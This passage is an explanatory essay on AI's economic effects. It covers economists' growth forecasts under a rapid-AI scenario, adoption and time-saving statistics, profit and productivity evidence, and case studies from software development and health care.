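*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and its academic partners, asked economists to forecast growth under something close to these conditions. It described three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any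 home or factory. An ability counted only if the AI cost no more than a person and was as reliable. The researchers told participants that the scenario described what AI could do, and that law, social norms and practical difficulties might delay its use.

The economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. The table shows each group's median forecast for annual growth in US output in 2045–49. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

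| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Range if rapid (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

At the growth rates the economists forecast, rapid progress would leave the economy about 25 percent larger in 2050 than their overall forecast implies. Growth would still be a little slower than the 4.06 percent a year the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973. When economists explained why such powerful technology would add so little, they most often cited slow and uneven diffusion. They gave electrification, cars and personal computers as examples.

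The sample was small, with 69 economists, only two of whom came from the organisers' list of famous names. But participants spent an average of about eight hours on the task. When Karger and colleagues weighted the answers by experience and region, the growth forecasts changed little.

Cunningham finds these answers hard to understand. The rapid scenario seems close to AGI to him, and it arrives in 2030, with two more decades of progress to follow. Yet by his reading, participants forecast growth only about 1.5 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Some participants have defended their moderate forecasts by saying that AGI could raise or lower output. He replies that they should then have given much wider ranges, and that even their pessimistic forecasts were higher for rapid progress than for the future overall.

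The ranges did widen, though mostly upwards. The middle 80 percent of the economists' pooled growth forecasts for 2025–29 ran from 0.7 to 4.6 percent overall and from 1.2 to 6.4 percent under rapid progress. This fits his complaint, since the economists seem to have regarded rapid progress as good for growth and only moderately unpredictable.

His criticism is weaker on the scenario itself. It refers to "most" tasks rather than all, and the remaining ones could hold back the rest. The economists' employment forecasts suggest they had such a world in mind. Under rapid progress, they expected 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62 percent now. If AI could do every job as cheaply as a person, it is hard to see why so many people would still have one. The survey is therefore good evidence of what economists expect from very capable AI, but weaker evidence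 of what they expect from AI that can do any human job.

Slow diffusion could justify the economists' growth forecasts, but only if it works as a fixed delay. With a delay of twenty years or more, an AI that arrived in 2030 would barely show in the figures for 2045–49. If people instead close a share of the gap between actual and potential output each year, the lag postpones growth without lowering the rate it finally reaches. In that case, if potential output doubled every year from 2030, actual output would be nearly doubling every year by 2040. The precedents the economists cited can't show which kind of lag applies, because potential output never grew fast enough in those cases for the two to look very different.

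Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. They present this as evidence against Cunningham's earlier argument that people mostly agree about the economics and disagree about the technology. But his argument does fit the best-known opponents, Narayanan and Kapoor on one side and the *AI 2027* team on the other. In November 2025, the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both groups expect AI to spread fairly gradually before "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both also accept that if companies developed and deployed such AI within the next decade, it would not be a normal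 technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can produce strong AGI in a laboratory. They expect AI to need long experience of real work, and they think people will still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. If they are right, AI would have to spread through hospitals, law firms and factories to learn what people there do. Much of the slow diffusion would therefore happen before AI could do every human job, and AI might then spread quickly because so many firms would already be using it.

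## What does the adoption of AI since 2022 show?

AI that can do parts of many jobs has been widely available since November 2022, though AI that can do every human job is still hypothetical. Different statistics measure how many people or firms use AI, how much of their work they use it for, and how much more they produce as a result. In the United States, which has some of the most detailed data, about half of workers used AI by 2026, but for about 6 percent of working hours. Its effect on national output was too small to see clearly in official figures.

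### The number of users

In 1984 a US government survey began asking people whether they used a computer. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, asked Americans aged 18 to 64 nearly the same questions about generative AI, so that they could compare the use of the two technologies the same number of years after each was introduced. They dated the personal computer from the IBM PC in 1981, the internet from its opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and generative AI from ChatGPT in 2022.

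| Technology | Years since its starting date | Share of people using it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 3 | 20% |
| Personal computer | 22 | 70% |
| Internet | 2 | 20% |
| Internet | 7 | 60% |
| Generative AI | 2 | 45% |
| Generative AI | 3.5 | 62% |

The first AI figure comes from the 2026 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. The second comes from the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which reports later rounds of the same survey.

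The difference between AI and computer adoption is smaller at work. In 1984, 25 percent of American workers used a computer for their jobs. Bick and colleagues first estimated that 27 percent used generative AI for their jobs in 2024, and concluded that it was spreading at work about as fast as the computer had. They have since raised the 2024 estimate to about 33 percent, and now conclude that AI is spreading faster. Outside work, AI was spreading faster even by their first estimate, with 34 percent of people using it in their own time, compared with 5 percent who used a computer at home in 1984.

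The starting dates are debatable, as they were for electricity. Several popular computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make computer adoption look even slower. Bick and colleagues chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

Firms report much less use than individuals do. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 20 to 23 percent expected to use it within six months. Fortune reported that the Census figure had reached a quarter by December 2026, slightly more than businesses had expected.

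### Why the surveys give different numbers

At the end of 2025, a reader could find respectable estimates of American AI adoption anywhere from 18 to 78 percent. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, sets them side by side:

| What the survey measures | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
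| Workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
| Workers whose firm uses any kind of AI | 78% |

Allen thinks survey estimates of AI adoption differ mainly because the surveys count different things. For example, a town might have nine shops that employ 10 people each and an insurer that employs 90. If only the insurer uses AI, and only half its staff do, then 10 percent of the town's firms use AI, 50 percent of its workers are at a firm that does, and 25 percent use it themselves. The United States is rather like this town, because firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of firms but employ only 27 percent of workers, and the largest firms use AI most.

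Weighting can't be the whole explanation, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses the same Census survey as the 18 percent figure, and when it weights firms by their number of employees, the estimate rises only to 32 percent. A survey of executives gives 78 percent on the same basis.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the wording of the survey questions. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and a factory that used it only for invoices could fairly answer no. When the bureau began asking about any business function, reported use rose by 47 percent among professional firms and by 159 percent among manufacturers. The results also depend on who answers. About a tenth of the people who fill in the Census form say they don't know whether their business uses AI, and senior executives may feel some pressure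 to say that theirs does.

Surveys of workers agree better than they first appear to, because they mostly differ in how often someone must use AI to count as a user. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* polls employees every quarter. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026, and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives recent results from the survey by Bick and colleagues. Together they make a fairly smooth staircase:

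| Use of AI at work, mid-2026 | Share of workers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup |
| At least once a month | 45% | Lazer and colleagues |
| In the past week | 39% | The FRED Blog |
| At least a few times a week | 32% | Gallup |
| Daily | 16% | Gallup |

The headline "half of workers use AI" and the headline "most workers don't use AI regularly" are therefore both true.

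### The share of working time

Workers used generative AI for 4.1 percent of their working hours in late 2024 and 6.3 percent by the second quarter of 2026. They also estimated how much longer the same work would have taken without it. Using these estimates, Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, put the saving at 1.4 percent of all working hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. That is about 20 minutes saved for every hour of use.

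The highest answer on their form is "more than four hours" a week, so it can't distinguish someone who saved five hours from someone who saved fifteen. This matters because the savings are very unequal. Lazer and colleagues found that 9 percent of workers save eight hours a week or more and account for over half of all the hours saved. Another 24 percent save between one and eight hours. Even if everyone in each group saved only the minimum, the average over all workers would be 0.96 hours, or 2.4 percent of a 40-hour week. The two surveys thus give similar totals, but hardly any workers save close to the average of 2 percent.

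AI use is also limited within most jobs. The St. Louis Fed column calls adoption "widespread" but "shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But when jobs are divided into tasks, such as analysing data or checking a document, fewer than 3 percent of the tasks are ones for which at least half of the workers who do them use AI. The most common uses also need the least preparation. In the spring of 2026, Gallup found that 51 percent of AI users wrote or edited with it and 49 percent searched or did research, while 16 percent used it for coding.

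### The effect on profits and output

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in business, found that 80 percent of those who use AI at work say it has made them more productive. But only 37 percent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6 percent credited AI with at least 5 percent of profit and described its value as significant, which was also unchanged.

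Gallup reports a similar contrast. In organisations that had adopted AI, 65 percent of employees said it had improved their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts every favourable answer and the second only the strongest. The share who called the effect on their productivity "extremely positive" was 17 percent, close to the 14 percent who strongly agreed that work had been transformed. Still, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), another Gallup report, gives a more specific reason to think that work has not changed much. Frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in how much they collaborate.

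National productivity growth has been good but not extraordinary. American output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a rate of 3.6 percent for that quarter alone, but quarterly figures vary a lot, and manufacturing productivity grew at only 0.3 percent.

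AI could account for about 0.3 percentage points of the year's 2.1 percent growth, if saved hours raise productivity at the rate Bick and colleagues estimated in their first paper. They used a standard model of production to convert savings of 1.4 percent of hours into a potential productivity gain of 1.1 percent. Hours saved rose from 1.8 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 2.2 percent a year later. A gain of 0.3 points would be worthwhile, but economists could not detect it in the national figures, which vary by more than that for many other reasons. The estimate assumes that people used the time they saved to produce more. Some may have gone home earlier, and Fortune (2026) reports that AI tools have increased the time some workers spend on certain tasks.

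Comparisons between industries so far suggest that AI has played a small part in recent productivity growth. Economists at the Kansas City Fed studied the pickup in productivity between late 2022 and mid-2025 and found that industries with more AI adoption tended to have faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the change in which industries were driving the total. The gains were also narrow. When the economists added up industries' contributions from weakest to strongest, the total didn't rise above zero until they had included about 64 percent of the economy. These figures may understate AI's effect, because firms that are reorganising can look less productive than they are, as in the productivity J-curve.

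### What each explanation predicts

There are two main explanations for this pattern of wide use and small effects. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the slow work of adjustment by users. Patel thinks the models lack abilities that a human employee has, above all learning on the job. The two make different predictions:

| Situation | If users' adjustment is the obstacle | If missing capability is the obstacle |
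|---|---|---|
| Models are already good enough for a task | Effects trail until firms reorganise | Effects follow soon after use |
| A much better model comes out | Not much changes at first | Use and spending jump, with little reorganisation |
| Similar firms can buy the same model | Their results differ according to how they adapt | Their results are similar |

The share of organisations in McKinsey's survey that saw any effect on profit stayed at 37 percent between the summers of 2025 and 2026, which fits the first explanation. Over the same period, models improved a great deal and the share of organisations using AI on a large scale rose from 38 to 44 percent. Patel could answer that the models of mid-2026 still fell short of what most jobs need, so their improvement would not yet show up in profits. The survey closed in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the effects of models released that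 autumn.

The firms that report the largest gains seem to support the first explanation more directly. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. However, this group included only 92 respondents, who rated their own firms, and those firms also tended to spend more on AI. The profit may also have come before the redesign, since a company already making money from AI has good reason to redesign around it.

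Differences between large and small organisations are perhaps more informative, since both can buy the same models. In one year, the share of large organisations using AI agents (systems that carry out several steps on their own) at scale rose from 27 to 40 percent, while the share of smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. Better models alone would not produce this difference unless the agents improved mainly at tasks that only large organisations have.

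### Software development

Software offers the best evidence for the view that capability comes first. About 80 percent of computer programmers use AI at work. Tinkoff and colleagues found that about a fifth of organisations, and 31 percent of the larger ones, already used coding agents widely. Programmers did not have to wait for their employers to redesign the company, because a coding agent works on the files they already have and they can often find out within minutes whether its program runs.

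Users have also started to invent with AI. In the McKinsey survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build its own with coding agents. Here AI has made co-invention cheaper, as Eloundou and colleagues suggested in 2023 that it might.

The evidence is mixed on whether this has made software firms more profitable. Managers report lower costs from AI most often in supply chains, service operations and manufacturing, and less often in software engineering, where AI use is much deeper. For revenue gains, software engineering ranks third, after marketing and product development. This may mean that firms use the saved time to write more software instead of employing fewer programmers. In late 2024, when coding tools were much weaker, workers in information services used AI for 14 percent of their work hours and saved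 time equal to 2.6 percent of those hours, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*.

Software is a poor test of the two explanations because both predict fast early adoption there. The models are unusually good at code, and programmers can also adjust unusually easily because their work is already digital, they choose many of their own tools, and they can undo most mistakes. A job in which the models were just as good but adjustment was harder would be a better test.

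### Health care

Only 10.4 percent of licensed practical nurses use AI at work. AI's missing capabilities explain most of this low rate without a theory of organisations, since a chatbot can't draw blood or prepare a treatment room.

By contrast, only 16.8 percent of medical secretaries use AI, although a common measure of exposure to AI predicts that 61 percent would. Their work includes writing letters, keeping records and arranging appointments, which language models handle well. The St. Louis Fed column points to privacy rules and the consequences of errors, which a more capable model would not remove by itself. A better model would make fewer errors, but a clinic would still have to confirm that before changing its rules.

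Special education teachers also handle confidential records, and they spend much of their time face to face with children, yet 70.9 percent of them use AI, about double what the exposure measures predict. Teachers have considerable freedom in how they prepare lessons, while medical secretaries usually work in a system that someone else has chosen. Receptionists' records are often not sensitive, but only 7.6 percent of receptionists use AI, a smaller share than among medical secretaries. Freedom to experiment may therefore affect adoption as much as privacy does.

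Some of the health care sector is keeping pace. McKinsey asked whether organisations had built software in-house instead of buying it. Of the 47 respondents from hospitals, clinics and health insurers who answered, 39 percent said theirs had, the second-highest share after the technology industry. Allen points out that official statistics count drug companies as manufacturing and much medical research as professional services, which makes health care look slower to adopt AI than it is.

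Health care appears to fit both explanations, for different workers. The obstacle for those who give bedside care is the limit on what AI can do, while adjustment looks like the larger obstacle for front-desk staff.

### Revenue

Spending is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer. In December 2025, Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. (Annualised revenue scales up a recent period, such as a month, to a full year, so it is higher than what a growing company has earned over the past year.) He also wrote that superforecasters had expected the two companies to reach only $90 billion by the end of the year.

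Patel's figure does not require much growth from there. Revenue would have to grow by about 32 percent a year to triple to $300 billion by mid-2030. He thinks companies would pay trillions for AI workers as good as people, but revenue would have to more than double every year to reach $2 trillion by the same date.

The fast revenue growth counts against any version of the adjustment story in which customers wait to spend until they have reorganised. It is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the economic effects come later, because a firm can spend heavily on a tool and get little from it for years, as many did with computers. It is also compatible with Patel's diagnosis, because revenue is still far below what he would expect if the models could replace office workers.

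Revenue can also grow quickly while most people's work hardly changes. Allen notes that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI. A coding agent can run for hours on one job, whereas an office worker may ask a chatbot two questions a day.

Spending by suppliers is weaker evidence than spending by customers. According to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*, the five largest cloud and data-centre companies were on course for more than $650 billion of capital spending in 2026. That figure reflects what the companies expect customers to buy, and their expectations could be wrong.

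### Cheap access and other confounding factors

In 1984 a computer was expensive and hard to move, and the early internet required a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT was free, and by 2022 nearly 97 percent of working-age Americans lived in a home with internet access. Any new website would have had the same advantage. Someone who expects a benefit worth $50 a year will try a free chatbot, but would not have bought a $3,000 computer for the same benefit. Equal rates of adoption therefore don't imply equal benefits, as Bick and colleagues acknowledge, and AI's faster adoption than the computer's is weak evidence that its larger effects will also arrive sooner. A fairer comparison would be with other free software that ran on devices people already owned.

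AI can also be expensive to use even when access is cheap. In the McKinsey survey, about 20 percent of respondents said their organisation limits its use of AI because of running costs. The price of processing a given amount of text has fallen, but the amount that companies process has risen faster, especially with coding agents. Some shallow use may therefore result from price rather than from a failure to reorganise or a missing ability.

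The comparison is also difficult because the models have improved while people were learning to use them. According to the St. Louis Fed column, people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users who do similar work. This suggests that people find more uses for AI with experience, in which case they will use it for more tasks even if the models don't improve. But early users may have been the people with the most to gain. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same workers through the release of a new model, and compare those whose employers changed how they work with those whose employers only gave them access.
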